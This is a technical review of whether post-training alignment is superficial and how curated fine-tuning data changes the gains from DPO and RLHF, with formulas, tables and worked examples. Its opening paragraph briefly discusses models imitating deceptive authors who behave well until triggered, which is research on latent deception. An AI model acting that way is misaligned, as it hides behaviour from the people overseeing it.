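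The critic of LIMA offers a theoretical argument for this second view. Base models imitate all kinds of authors, including deceptive ones who behave well until something triggers them. A small set of good answers could come from an honest author or a deceptive one, so fine-tuning on it cannot separate the two. The critic exempts RLHF on the grounds that it stops the model from being purely a text predictor. This exemption is the weak part of the argument, because comparisons also cover a finite number of prompts, and a deceptive author who behaved well on all of them would win as often as an honest one. Comparisons do have a more modest advantage over SFT, since they include bad answers labelled as bad.

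The predictions directly test how much the two stages overlap, so neither outcome would prove or disprove the hypothesis. The gain from preference training could remain even if alignment were entirely a matter of style, because the people who curate examples and the people who judge comparisons may like different styles. The gain could also vanish if both stages teach the same real skill.

### Which words does alignment change?

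*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) provides the most direct evidence for the hypothesis by comparing a base model with its aligned version one token at a time. The aligned model answers a question, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, the base model receives the question and the aligned model's answer so far, and ranks every possible next token. The position is unshifted if the aligned model's token ranks first, marginal if it ranks second or third, and shifted if it ranks lower.

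Across 1,000 questions, the base version of Llama 2 7B ranked the chat version's token first at 77.7% of positions and in the top three at 92.2%. The tokens it ranked below third were mostly words such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember", along with apologies and safety warnings. In an answer about a dog breed, it ranked "Chihuahua" and the figures for the dog's size first. The two versions differed most in the first few tokens and less as the answer went on.

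Lin and colleagues found similarly small shares of shifted tokens in Llama 2 Chat, which had been through RLHF, and in two models that had only had SFT. Many of the shifted words were also the same. This fits the idea that SFT and RLHF change a model in similar ways. However, the models were trained on different data, and each was compared only with its base model. Isolating the effect of preference training would require comparing Llama 2 Chat with its own SFT checkpoint.

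The percentages also understate how much a few tokens can matter. At this rate, a 250-token answer has about 20 shifted positions, and the base model would have chosen a different token at about 56. After each difference, the method continues from the aligned model's token. If the base model were generating the answer alone, it might go wrong at the first of these positions and never recover.

*Sparse but Critical* (2026), by a team at Alibaba, tests this point on models trained with RLVR. Depending on the training method, 83% to 98% of token positions showed almost no change from the base model, Qwen2.5-32B. When the base model wrote solutions to competition mathematics problems, replacing a small fraction of its tokens with the trained model's recovered the improvement from training. Putting a similarly small number of the base model's tokens into the trained model's solutions erased the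 improvement. A change can therefore affect few tokens and still decide whether an answer is right, which undermines the claim about style. The trained model mostly chose tokens that were already plausible under the base model, which supports the claim about pretraining.

SFT and reinforcement learning also seem to change different words. *Sparse but Critical* found that SFT shifted far more positions than RLVR did. *The Imitation Game* (2026) applied the method of Lin and colleagues to reasoning tasks and found that SFT shifted many formatting and descriptive words, while reinforcement learning shifted a small set of words mostly related to computation and reasoning. Neither result necessarily applies to training on preference pairs, because their labels record which answer someone liked and may have little to do with correctness.

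### Can a prompt replace both stages?

If alignment only selects a style, a prompt might select it without any training. Lin and colleagues wrote a 1,011-token prompt called URIAL, which contains general instructions and three example questions with carefully styled answers. The answers open by engaging with the question, list numbered points and end with a summary. One of them responds to a request for ways to torture a friend who stole money.

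GPT-4 rated the resulting answers from 1 to 5 for qualities such as helpfulness and depth, and ChatGPT rated safety. Llama 2 70B averaged 3.33 with a plain template and 4.74 with URIAL, slightly above the official chat version's 4.67. Mistral 7B with URIAL also scored higher than its official SFT version (4.63 against 4.44), but Llama 2 7B with URIAL scored slightly lower than its chat version (4.33 against 4.47). Taken at face value, the 70B result implies that SFT and RLHF together add nothing over URIAL, so RLHF would have nothing to add after good SFT either.

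URIAL did not generalise well. In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) ran it on MT-Bench with more base models, including the base version of GPT-4, which OpenAI let them use. Some of their scores follow.

| Base model | URIAL, first turn | URIAL, second turn | Official tuned version, first turn | Official tuned version, second turn |
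|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 5.86 | 7.31 | 6.39 |
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 6.61 | 7.37 | 7.03 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 5.09 | 8.96 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 5.04 | 8.96 | 9.03 |

URIAL won the first turn only for Mistral 7B v0.1 and Llama 2 70B, both of which Lin and colleagues had tested. Between Llama 2 and Llama 3, the prompted score on the first turn hardly moved, while the tuned score rose by 1.6 points. One reading is that Meta's later post-training added things that three examples can't convey. (The base models differ too, so the better base may simply have responded more to tuning.)

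The second-turn scores are a less fair test, because URIAL's examples contain no follow-up questions. When Zhao and colleagues added a second turn to each example, Llama 3.1 8B's score on follow-ups rose from 5.31 to 6.44, compared with 7.73 for the official version.

Part of URIAL's success also came from its decoding settings. Lin and colleagues always took the most probable token and penalised repetition. With those settings and no examples, Mistral 7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on the first turn, against 7.00 with URIAL. This weakens the case for crediting the examples, but it is good evidence for the claim about pretraining, since the base model could already follow many instructions.

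A further experiment shows that the examples convey more than style. Zhao and colleagues took a prompt with six examples and moved each answer along by one, so that every question was paired with the answer to a different question. The wording, tone and layout of the answers stayed the same, but Llama 3.1 8B's score fell from 7.81 to 2.13, on a scale whose minimum is 1. The model also learns from the examples whether an answer should address its question.

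Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, got closer to imitating an RLHF-trained model by giving base models example answers together with hints about what the aligned model's answer contained. The results resembled the aligned model's answers as closely as those answers resembled one another. So the base models could produce such answers, but the hints supplied some of the content that alignment would otherwise have to select. On a set of contested questions, GPT-4 rated the depth of Llama 2 7B's answers at 3.18 with URIAL alone, and the chat version's at 4.48. The chat version's answers were also about twice as long, and a preference for longer answers could explain part of the gap in ratings.

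### Do a few examples suffice?

Chat ratings are the test on which a small set looks best. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, turned to tasks with checkable answers. They fine-tuned base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, coding, instruction-following or questions that take several steps to answer. Scores kept rising, roughly as a power law:

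$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

Here $P$ is the score, $D$ is the number of examples, and $b$ is a constant fitted to each model and task. If $b$ were 5, ten times as many examples would multiply the score by about 1.6. The curve must flatten eventually, but it had not done so even with all the available training data.

To see what the later examples were adding, Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type of error. Formatting errors had mostly stopped falling after 100 examples. Errors of reasoning and arithmetic continued to fall with 1,000 examples and with the full set. The hypothesis is right about the formatting, then, and wrong to treat it as the whole task. (They also report that total errors correlate more closely with reasoning errors than with formatting errors. For mathematics the $r^2$ values are 0.98 and 0.93, which is too small a difference to prove much.)

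In a more striking comparison, they trained Llama 3 8B on LIMA's own examples and, separately, on 1,000 examples of the task in question.

| Test | Accuracy after LIMA | Accuracy after task examples | GPT-4o prefers LIMA model | GPT-4o prefers task model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 14.7% | 46.5% | 84.4% | 0.24% |
| SubQA (multi-step questions) | 21% | 36% | 20% | 57% |

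On the mathematics problems, GPT-4o, given the judging prompt from the LIMA paper, preferred the model that was usually wrong. LIMA's success with judges is therefore weak evidence of how well it reasons. If a similar judge labelled the preference pairs for the second stage, DPO would reward the more pleasant answer whether or not it was correct, and a model trained on curated data might seem to have nothing left to gain from DPO.

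To test knowledge, the same team wrote questions about 100 news events from after Llama 3 8B's training cutoff. They then used the events to fine-tune both the base model and a version already trained on multi-step questions. On simple questions about the news, the base model scored 65% and the other version 81%. On questions that required another step, such as naming the father of the singer in the story, they scored 37% and 55%. Fine-tuning can evidently add facts, and earlier fine-tuning can make a model better at using them. This is partly consistent with LIMA's claim, which includes the word "almost", and a hundred events add very little to what a model learns in pretraining.

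Whether a small set is enough may depend on the base model. In *Investigating Multilingual Instruction-Tuning*, Weber, Thellmann and colleagues (2024) translated LIMA into German, French, Italian and Spanish, and compared it with Bactrian-X, which has 64,000 examples per language with answers generated by GPT-3.5. They tested the models on MT-Bench in these four languages and English. A multilingual 7-billion-parameter model generally did better after training on Bactrian-X, so they conclude that the superficial alignment hypothesis does not hold in general for models of this size. The larger Mixtral 8x7B did well with small sets.

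The evidence for that conclusion is limited. When Weber and colleagues cut Bactrian-X to the size of LIMA, it still generally beat LIMA, so some of its advantage came from the answers or from flaws in the translation. In the relevant comparison, the full set beat the reduced one, but they scored each model only once per language. They also never trained Mixtral on the full set because of the cost, so its good results with about 1,000 examples don't rule out that it would have improved with 64,000.

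In *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, an essay in the newsletter Interconnects, Lambert accepts the claim about pretraining but not the one about small sets. He thinks post-training mostly draws out abilities that a base model already has, but that this is a large job. His example is the Allen Institute's OLMoE Instruct, whose average score rose from 35 to 48 between two versions with nearly the same pretraining. He says a few thousand examples can transform results on AlpacaEval or MT-Bench without doing the same for harder skills. He also notes that reinforcement learning on a few thousand mathematics problems can beat SFT on millions of solutions. If he is right, a later stage of training can still draw out much more of an ability the base model already had, even after a great deal of SFT.

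### How much fits in the output layer?

These studies disagree partly because "superficial" has no fixed meaning. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, define it by where in the network a change can be stored. A language model first turns the text so far into a vector $h_t$, using many layers that relate the tokens to one another. A final matrix $W$ then converts the vector into a score for each possible next token:

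$$l_t = W h_t$$

Chen and colleagues froze all the layers of the base model and trained only an adjustment to $W$, to bring the base model's probabilities as close as possible to the aligned model's. Whatever the adjustment captures counts as superficial, because it changes how the model picks words but not how it processes the text. The results for Llama 2 7B were as follows.

| Version | GSM8K accuracy | True and informative answers (TruthfulQA) | Toxicity (lower is better) | Harm score (lower is better) |
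|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 3.7% | 34% | 0.77 | 3.84 |
| Base with URIAL | 4.9% | 41% | 0.00 | 1.29 |
| Base trained on LIMA | 5.8% | 42% | 0.86 | 4.63 |
| Base with adjusted output layer | 14.0% | 66% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Chat | 23.0% | 68% | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The adjusted layer reproduced all of the chat model's improvement in safety and toxicity. Averaged over the 7B and 13B models, it recovered 78% of the improvement in truthfulness and 58% in mathematics. For example, when asked for the total cost of some pastries, the adjusted model set out the steps neatly, as the chat model did, but added 204, 160 and 330 to get 894, while the chat model correctly got 694.

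The LIMA row matters most for preference training. Safe behaviour was superficial by this definition, yet LIMA's examples failed to teach it and left the model more toxic and more harmful than before. Only 13 of those examples deal with toxic or malicious requests, and most of the rest teach the model to help. A curated set can therefore miss even a shallow change, which leaves an easy gain for a later stage. But URIAL, with a set of rules and a single ethically sensitive example, did nearly as well as the adjusted layer on safety, so LIMA's failure may be due more to what its curators included than to a limit on what examples can teach.

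We can't infer from the experiment how few examples would be enough, because the adjustment was trained on the chat model's full probabilities at every token. We also can't distinguish the gains Llama 2 Chat made through SFT from those it made through RLHF.

### Superficiality in kilobytes

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, propose a definition that doesn't mention style or layers. They ask how long a computer program must be to reach a given score on a task, if it can use the model's weights for free. Formally, the complexity of task $T$ at score $\delta$, given a model $\theta$, is

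$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}(P_\theta) \geq \delta\}$$

where $P_\theta$ is a program $P$ with access to the model. Without a model, a program that solved school mathematics problems written in ordinary English would presumably be very long. The hypothesis becomes the claim that for many such tasks, access to a pretrained model makes a short program sufficient.

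Nobody can compute the true minimum length, but the length of any program that works is an upper limit. Vergara-Browne and colleagues built three types of program. The shortest put a few examples into a prompt. Longer ones contain training examples and fine-tune the model on them, and the longest contain an adapter, a small set of extra weights. The researchers compress the text using the model, so a token to which the model gives probability $p$ takes about $-\log_2 p$ bits. A token with probability one half takes one bit, and a less likely token takes more. If LIMA's 750,000 tokens averaged 2 bits each (an assumed figure), the dataset would fit in about 190 kilobytes.

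On GSM8K, the base models alone scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. A program of 4,358 bits, or just over half a kilobyte, raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to 72.2%. A program of about 151 kilobytes, nearly 280 times as large, raised it to 78.4%. Programs much longer than that brought no substantial improvement.

This gives Vergara-Browne and colleagues a reply to the finding that scores keep rising with more examples. They argue that a high score can require little information even if some targets require a lot. The reply works, but it weakens their hypothesis. They set no threshold for a short program or a high score, and they claim only that many tasks fit the description, so a task that needs more data can't count against the hypothesis. They also measure the size of the finished program and ignore what it takes to find it. An adapter of a few hundred kilobytes might still need a large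 dataset to train.

They also compared models before and after post-training. The pretrained 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 needed about 625 kilobytes to reach its best score on GSM8K and about 3 megabytes on IFEval. After post-training, making the program longer than about 1.25 kilobytes made little difference. Post-training also raised the best achievable scores. For SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, the best score rose from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K and from 49.6% to 70.5% on IFEval. Both models' post-training included training data for these two tests, which may account for part of the effect.

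An entire preference-training stage could be superficial, in the sense that a short program can reproduce it, and still improve the model a great deal. A preference label records which of two answers is better, so it carries at most one bit. A program that regenerated the answers from the model and a fixed random seed would need only 7.5 kilobytes to store 60,000 labels, plus space for the prompts.

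### What remains of the hypothesis?

A moderate version of the claim about pretraining holds, which is that base models already contain most of the knowledge an assistant needs and often require only a little information to use it. This is compatible with either prediction about the gain from preference training, because SFT, preference training or both can bring out an ability learned in pretraining.

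The claim that a small curated set is enough holds best for the tone and layout of single answers, where 100 examples or even a prompt can produce most of the improvement. If the comparisons used in preference training reward only tone and layout, they should add little after tuning on a curated set. The evidence is against extending this to mathematics, multi-step questions or safety, so the strongest version of the hypothesis, that alignment is only style and a thousand examples are enough for everything, is wrong.

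None of these studies measured how much preference training adds after curated SFT, so the question remains open. The token comparisons and the output-layer experiment contrast a base model with a finished one, the tests of dataset size stop after SFT, and the kilobyte measurements treat post-training as a single step.

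## Why might better examples leave less to gain, or give a better start?

Ideally, preference optimisation would produce the model that exactly maximises its objective. The formula for that model shows two reasons why a curated SFT model may gain less. It may have fewer bad answers for training to remove, or its answers may have become too similar. In the second case, it can end up behind a model that started out worse.

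### The ideal result

RLHF and DPO are built on the same objective. For a prompt $x$, the aim is to find the model $\pi$ with the highest value of

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward for answer $y$, and the KL divergence is the average of $\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ over the new model's own answers. It is zero when the two models are identical and positive otherwise. Putting both terms under one logarithm gives

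$$J(\pi) = -\beta\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}$$

The quantities in the denominator do not add up to 1. Dividing each by their sum, $Z(x)$, turns them into a proper set of probabilities:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The objective then equals $\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. Only the KL term depends on $\pi$, and it reaches its minimum of zero when $\pi$ is $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ maximises the objective. Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO by rearranging the formula for $\pi^*$ to give the reward.

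At its optimum, preference optimisation reweights answers that the SFT model already gives. In the Bradley–Terry model, an answer with one more unit of reward than its rival has a 73% chance of being preferred. With $\beta$ at 1, that extra unit multiplies the answer's odds against its rival under the SFT model by 2.7. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the factor is about 22,000. An answer with zero probability under the SFT model stays at zero whatever its reward.

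### Why the spread of answers matters

Let $\lambda = 1/\beta$ be the strength of the push. As $\lambda$ grows from zero, the ideal model moves away from the SFT model towards higher rewards. A derivation in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) gives the speed. The first derivative of $\log Z$ with respect to $\lambda$ is the average reward, and the second derivative is the variance of the reward, so

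$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[r] = \text{Var}_{\pi_\lambda}(r)$$

For a weak push, the variance has hardly changed from its starting value, and the gain is approximately

$$\text{gain} \approx \frac{\text{Var}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(r)}{\beta}$$

The SFT model's average reward does not appear in this expression, so two SFT models with very different averages will gain the same amount if their rewards have the same spread.

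The relevant spread is in the rewards for different answers to the same prompt. Suppose a model has one excellent answer to each easy question and one poor answer to each hard question, and never varies them. Its rewards vary a great deal across the test, but the variance for each prompt is zero, so preference optimisation has nothing to reweight.

The variance also helps explain the dispute over style. Suppose the reward is the sum of a style score and a correctness score, which vary independently across the SFT model's answers. The formula then reweights style and correctness separately, and the total gain is the sum of the two gains. Curated examples that make the style uniform remove the gain from style but not the gain from correctness.

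### A worked example

In this example, a prompt has three possible answers, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and $\beta$ is 1. An uncurated SFT model gives them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, for an average reward of 0.70. Multiplying these probabilities by $e^0$, $e^1$ and $e^2$ (1, 2.72 and 7.39) gives weights of 0.50, 0.82 and 1.48. Dividing the weights by their sum, 2.79, gives new probabilities of 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53, which raise the average reward to 1.35. The table compares this model with two invented curated ones.

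| SFT data | Probabilities of rewards 0, 1 and 2 | Variance | Average before | Average after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncurated | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 1.35 | 0.65 |
| Narrow curated | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.21 | 0.21 |
| Broad curated | 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.56 | 1.20 | 1.65 | 0.45 |

The narrow model nearly always gives the decent middle answer. It starts 0.30 ahead of the uncurated model and finishes 0.14 behind, because curation has removed excellent answers along with bad ones. The broad model also gains less than the uncurated one, but still finishes 0.30 ahead. Both interactions are negative (−0.44 and −0.20), so a smaller gain alone is not enough to tell whether the curation was harmful.

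The variance predicts the first two gains closely but overestimates the third, because the broad model is nearing the maximum reward of 2. As more of its answers reach that maximum, its variance falls from 0.56 to 0.32, and further optimisation raises its average reward by less and less.

Whether the narrow model finishes behind the uncurated model also depends on how strongly preference optimisation changes the models, which $\beta$ controls. With any $\beta$ above about 1.5, the narrow model finishes ahead. At $\beta = 10$, for example, its final average is 1.02, compared with 0.76 for the uncurated model. With a very small $\beta$, the averages of all three models approach 2 and the differences disappear.

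Which SFT model ranks higher can depend on whether an experimenter uses the same $\beta$ for both or lets both move the same KL distance from their starting points. With $\beta$ at 1, the uncurated model moves 0.32 and the narrow model moves 0.11. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.61 for the narrow model would let it move as far as the uncurated model, and it would then reach 1.37, slightly ahead of the uncurated model.

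### Coverage: are the good answers still there?

Variance in reward predicts the gain well when preference optimisation is weak. When it is strong, the gain depends mainly on whether the SFT model still gives the best answers often enough for training to find them. If each model in the example produced eight answers, the chance of at least one with a reward of 2 would be 83% for the uncurated model, 57% for the narrow one and 98% for the broad one.

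Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, turn this idea into a measure. Let $\pi$ be a model that does the task well and $\hat\pi$ the model about to undergo further training. The coverage profile is

$$\text{Cov}_N(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi) = \mathbb{P}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)} \geq N\right]$$

This is the share of the good model's answers that $\hat\pi$ gives at most $1/N$ as often as the good model does, so a low value means good coverage. If the good model always gives the answer worth 2, it gives that answer 5 times as often as the uncurated model, 10 times as often as the narrow one and 2.5 times as often as the broad one. At $N = 8$, only the narrow model fails, because only its ratio is above 8.

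Chen, Huang and colleagues prove that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for best-of-$N$ sampling, which draws $N$ answers and keeps the best, to work. They are more cautious about reinforcement learning, where some form of coverage is thought to be necessary but the theory is less complete.

Their results also give a reason not to judge an SFT model by its loss alone. The loss averages the log-probabilities of the example answers, whereas coverage depends on the answers to which the model assigns very little probability. When they trained models on a graph-reasoning task, the KL divergence from the training data kept falling while coverage sometimes got worse. For large $N$, coverage was the better predictor of whether at least one of $N$ sampled answers would be correct. The SFT checkpoint with the lowest loss is therefore not necessarily the best starting point for preference training.

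### When other models wrote the pairs

The ideal formula assumes a reward for every answer, but DPO sees only the answers in its pairs. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, work out what DPO would converge to with any set of pairs. Let $\pi_w$ be the distribution of chosen answers and $\pi_l$ the distribution of rejected ones, with the two drawn independently. The model that minimises the DPO loss satisfies

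$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The ratio replaces the reward. An answer becomes more likely if it is chosen more often than it is rejected.

If an outside model writes the chosen answers, the SFT model writes the rejected ones, and $\beta$ is 1, then $\pi_l$ equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The two cancel, leaving $\pi_w$. Every SFT model therefore ends up imitating the chosen answers equally well, and the curated model's lead disappears. With a fixed public set of pairs, $\pi_l$ is the same for every SFT model, so the result still depends on the SFT model. The next table uses the three models from before and chosen answers with probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. In the public set, the rejected answers have the same distribution as the uncurated model's.

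| SFT data | Average before | After DPO, rejecting the model's own answers | After DPO on the public set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncurated | 0.70 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Narrow curated | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.25 |
| Broad curated | 1.20 | 1.50 | 1.71 |

The exact tie holds only when $\beta$ is 1. At 0.5, the models trained with their own answers as the rejected ones would reach 1.84, 1.92 and 1.72. The narrow model would come first because excellent answers are rare in its own output, so they stand out more among the chosen answers.

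The formula also suggests that chosen answers matter more than rejected ones. In experiments by Pan and colleagues, better chosen answers consistently improved DPO, while changing the quality of the rejected answers made little difference. If a curated SFT model already writes answers as good as the chosen ones in an old preference dataset, training on that dataset would improve it little. In the setting where all models converge on $\pi_w$, a model that started above 1.50 would get worse.

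When the model that wrote the preference pairs is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues recommend fine-tuning the reference model on the chosen answers before running DPO. This reduces the mismatch between the two models, but it also gives a curated and an uncurated model the same extra SFT, which may erase some of the difference an experimenter wants to measure.

### Probability can leak to answers outside the pairs

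DPO's loss compares only the two answers in a pair, so it does not constrain any others. Suppose the SFT model gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each and never gives a third. The ideal result after DPO might be 0.6, 0.4 and 0, but 0.57, 0.38 and 0.05 would have the same loss, because the first answer is 1.5 times as likely as the second in both cases. The loss would not penalise the third answer even if it were nonsense.

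Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, use a similar three-answer case to prove that DPO needs stronger coverage than RLHF. To guarantee a good result, DPO needs a reference model that covers every answer a trained model might give:

$$\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} \leq C \quad \text{for every possible model } \pi$$

RLHF needs this only for models close to the reference, because it samples the model's own answers during training and applies the KL penalty to them. A real language model gives almost every text some probability, so $C$ is rarely infinite, but it can be so large that the guarantee is useless. Narrowing the SFT model makes $C$ larger.

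The leak also appeared in practice when Song and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model to summarise posts. DPO moved the model to a KL distance of 69 from its reference. Adding a penalty on the model's own samples cut the distance to 49 and raised the model's win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 44.4% to 50.5%.

Probability that leaks to answers outside the preference data can be useful if those answers are better. In a theorem by Pan and colleagues, DPO leaves the probability of an answer unchanged if it is absent from the data, but real networks cannot adjust each answer separately. Song and colleagues give an example in which an answer's features determine its probability. If the worst, middle and best of three answers start at one third each, and the middle one shares half its features with each of the others, learning that the middle answer beats the worst could change their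 probabilities to 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67 respectively. Both answers in the pair become less likely, while the probability of the best answer, which was never in the data, doubles.

In *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences*, Yin, Ni and colleagues (2025) use the same behaviour to predict when DPO is worth adding. If the examples already contain a demonstrably best solution, such as a program that passes every test, SFT can teach it directly and DPO may move probability away from it. If better solutions probably exist but nobody has found them, as with the fastest program, DPO might find them. Their results on six kinds of coding preference matched this prediction. However, their argument about correctness is too strong because it assumes that SFT raises the probability of a correct answer to 1. SFT can do this for training prompts, but that does not guarantee correct programs for new ones.

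### What happens when DPO rejects an unlikely answer

The formulas describe only the end of training. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, studied how models change during training and identified a problem they call the squeezing effect. It is easiest to see in a simplified model where only the output layer learns. Training against a rejected token lowers its score and raises the score of each other token in proportion to its own current probability, so the score of the most likely of these other tokens rises most.

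Suppose four possible next tokens have probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01. One large update against the last token, the rejected one, changes them to 0.80, 0.14, 0.06 and 0.002. The rejected token started at only 0.01, so nearly all of the top token's gain of 0.10 comes from the two middle tokens, which were not rejected. The same update against the most likely token would give 0.60, 0.28, 0.11 and 0.01, which spreads the probabilities more evenly.

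Squeezing is therefore strongest when the SFT model is already very confident and the rejected answer is one it would hardly ever write. A model fine-tuned on narrow curated data and then trained on preference pairs from other models meets both conditions. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) likewise attributes squeezing in vision-language models to rejected answers that are too easy. DPO reduces the weight of such pairs during training, but often not enough to prevent the damage.

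In principle, raising the chosen answer's probability should offset this. Ren's thesis *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), which develops the same work, shows that the side effects cancel when the two updates apply to the same context. After the first word where the answers differ, however, the two answers' tokens have different contexts, so the cancellation weakens.

Ren checked the theory on models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters by tracking the probabilities of many kinds of answer. When DPO followed ten epochs of SFT, chosen answers, rejected answers, paraphrases and random strings of words all became less likely. The probability moved to the sequence formed by taking the model's most likely token at each position, which need not be a sensible answer. To make the rejected answers more likely before DPO, Ren also included them in the SFT data. The resulting model was slightly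 worse than an ordinary SFT model before DPO but better after it.

Squeezing may raise the average score if curation has made the most likely answer a good one, because it concentrates probability on that answer. It will still reduce the variety of answers, which leaves any later stage fewer different ones to learn from.

### Imperfect rewards and unfinished training

A judge or reward model may rank good answers above bad ones but fail to rank excellent answers above good ones. In the worked example, suppose it assigns rewards of 0, 2 and 1 when the true values are 0, 1 and 2. Training towards these mistaken rewards with $\beta$ at 1 gives the following average true values.

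| SFT data | Before | After accurate rewards | After mistaken rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncurated | 0.70 | 1.35 | 1.01 |
| Narrow curated | 1.00 | 1.21 | 1.03 |
| Broad curated | 1.20 | 1.65 | 1.21 |

The uncurated model still benefits because it produces many bad answers that the judge can identify. The curated models gain almost nothing because most of their remaining variation is between answers that the judge ranks wrongly. When preference training changes the model only slightly, the variance in the earlier formula is replaced by the covariance between the true reward and the one used in training. Preference training is therefore worthwhile for a better SFT model only if the judge is more discerning.

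By an identity in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025), mistaken rewards lower the objective $J$ by $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the model trained on them to the ideal one. Here the shortfall is 0.36 for the uncurated model, 0.16 for the narrow one and 0.44 for the broad one. Variety helps when the rewards are accurate, but it also lets inaccurate rewards move the model further from the ideal.

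In *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Hong and colleagues (2026) sampled answers from a strong model that interprets images and selected preference pairs in two ways. The model's average on three benchmarks started at 81.1. It fell to 75.8 after training on pairs chosen by a coarse measure of outcome, and rose to 82.7 after training on pairs chosen with a detailed checklist for each question. The comparison used only one starting model, so it does not show whether a weaker one would have benefited from the coarse measure.

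Unfinished training matters even when the rewards are accurate. If $\beta$ were 0.1 in the worked example, the ideal formula would give all three models an average of 2.00, with no lasting difference between them. An answer one unit better than its rival would end up more probable unless the SFT model gave it less than about 1/22,000 of the rival's probability. Real runs stop long before reaching this ideal result, so the final score also depends on how quickly each model improves.

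*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that reinforcement learning is slow when rewards have low variance at the start. The same reward model can therefore work well for one SFT model and poorly for another. The proof does not directly apply to DPO, but a similar problem arises when the SFT model writes both answers in each pair. Two random answers from the narrow model have equal rewards 66% of the time, compared with 38% for the uncurated model and 36% for the broad one. The label on a tied pair is random, so the narrow model would need far more comparisons to learn the same amount.

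### Which curated sets should narrow the spread?

What follows is prediction, since the theory does not establish how much real curated sets reduce the variance of rewards.

Training on answers in a uniform style, like LIMA's, should make a model's answers more alike in style, but not necessarily in accuracy. Training for many epochs should make them even more alike. In Ren's experiments, SFT steadily raised the probability of the exact training answer, while paraphrases became more likely at first and then less likely. Models trained on small curated sets usually see each example more times, so they should lose more good alternative answers. LIMA's rising perplexity on unseen answers fits this prediction, though perplexity can rise for other reasons.

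Using few prompts should have a similar effect on questions that resemble them, because the model is trained on only a few ways to respond. The effect on very different questions is harder to predict. A thousand examples may leave much of the base model's variety on those questions unchanged, including its bad answers, so preference training would have more to correct.

Choosing diverse prompts may not help, because the variety that matters is among answers to the same prompt. Deita's check for near-duplicates, for example, isn't designed to include several good answers to one question. Ren suggests fine-tuning on varied valid answers before DPO, which would bring the model closer to the broad one in the worked example.

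An experimenter could test these predictions before any preference training. They could sample, say, 16 answers from each SFT model to each of several hundred new prompts, score the answers with the same reward model, and calculate the average and variance of the scores for each prompt. If the curated model has a higher average and a similar variance, it should keep its lead. If its variance is much lower, DPO should help it less, and it may lose its lead.

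## What happens when DPO follows curated and less curated sets?

A model fine-tuned on better examples usually gains less from DPO but usually still finishes ahead. The size of the difference in gains is hard to establish because most comparisons change the preference pairs as well as the SFT data. In the best-controlled comparison, which uses the same pairs throughout, the gains are almost equal. Most of the less curated sets had also been filtered to some extent, so these results compare more curation with less rather than with none.

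### Deita and Zephyr

Liu and colleagues designed Deita for SFT and ran DPO only once, as a reference point. They applied it to the Mistral-7B model they had trained on 6,000 selected examples, and compared the result with Zephyr, a chat model that Hugging Face built on the same base with 200,000 SFT examples and 60,000 preference pairs.

| Test | Deita, before and after DPO | Gain | Zephyr, before and after DPO | Gain | Interaction |
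|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 7.22 → 7.55 | 0.33 | 5.32 → 7.34 | 2.02 | −1.69 |
| AlpacaEval (%) | 80.78 → 90.06 | 9.28 | 75.12 → 90.60 | 15.48 | −6.20 |
| ARC | 57.76 → 66.21 | 8.45 | 57.68 → 62.03 | 4.35 | +4.10 |
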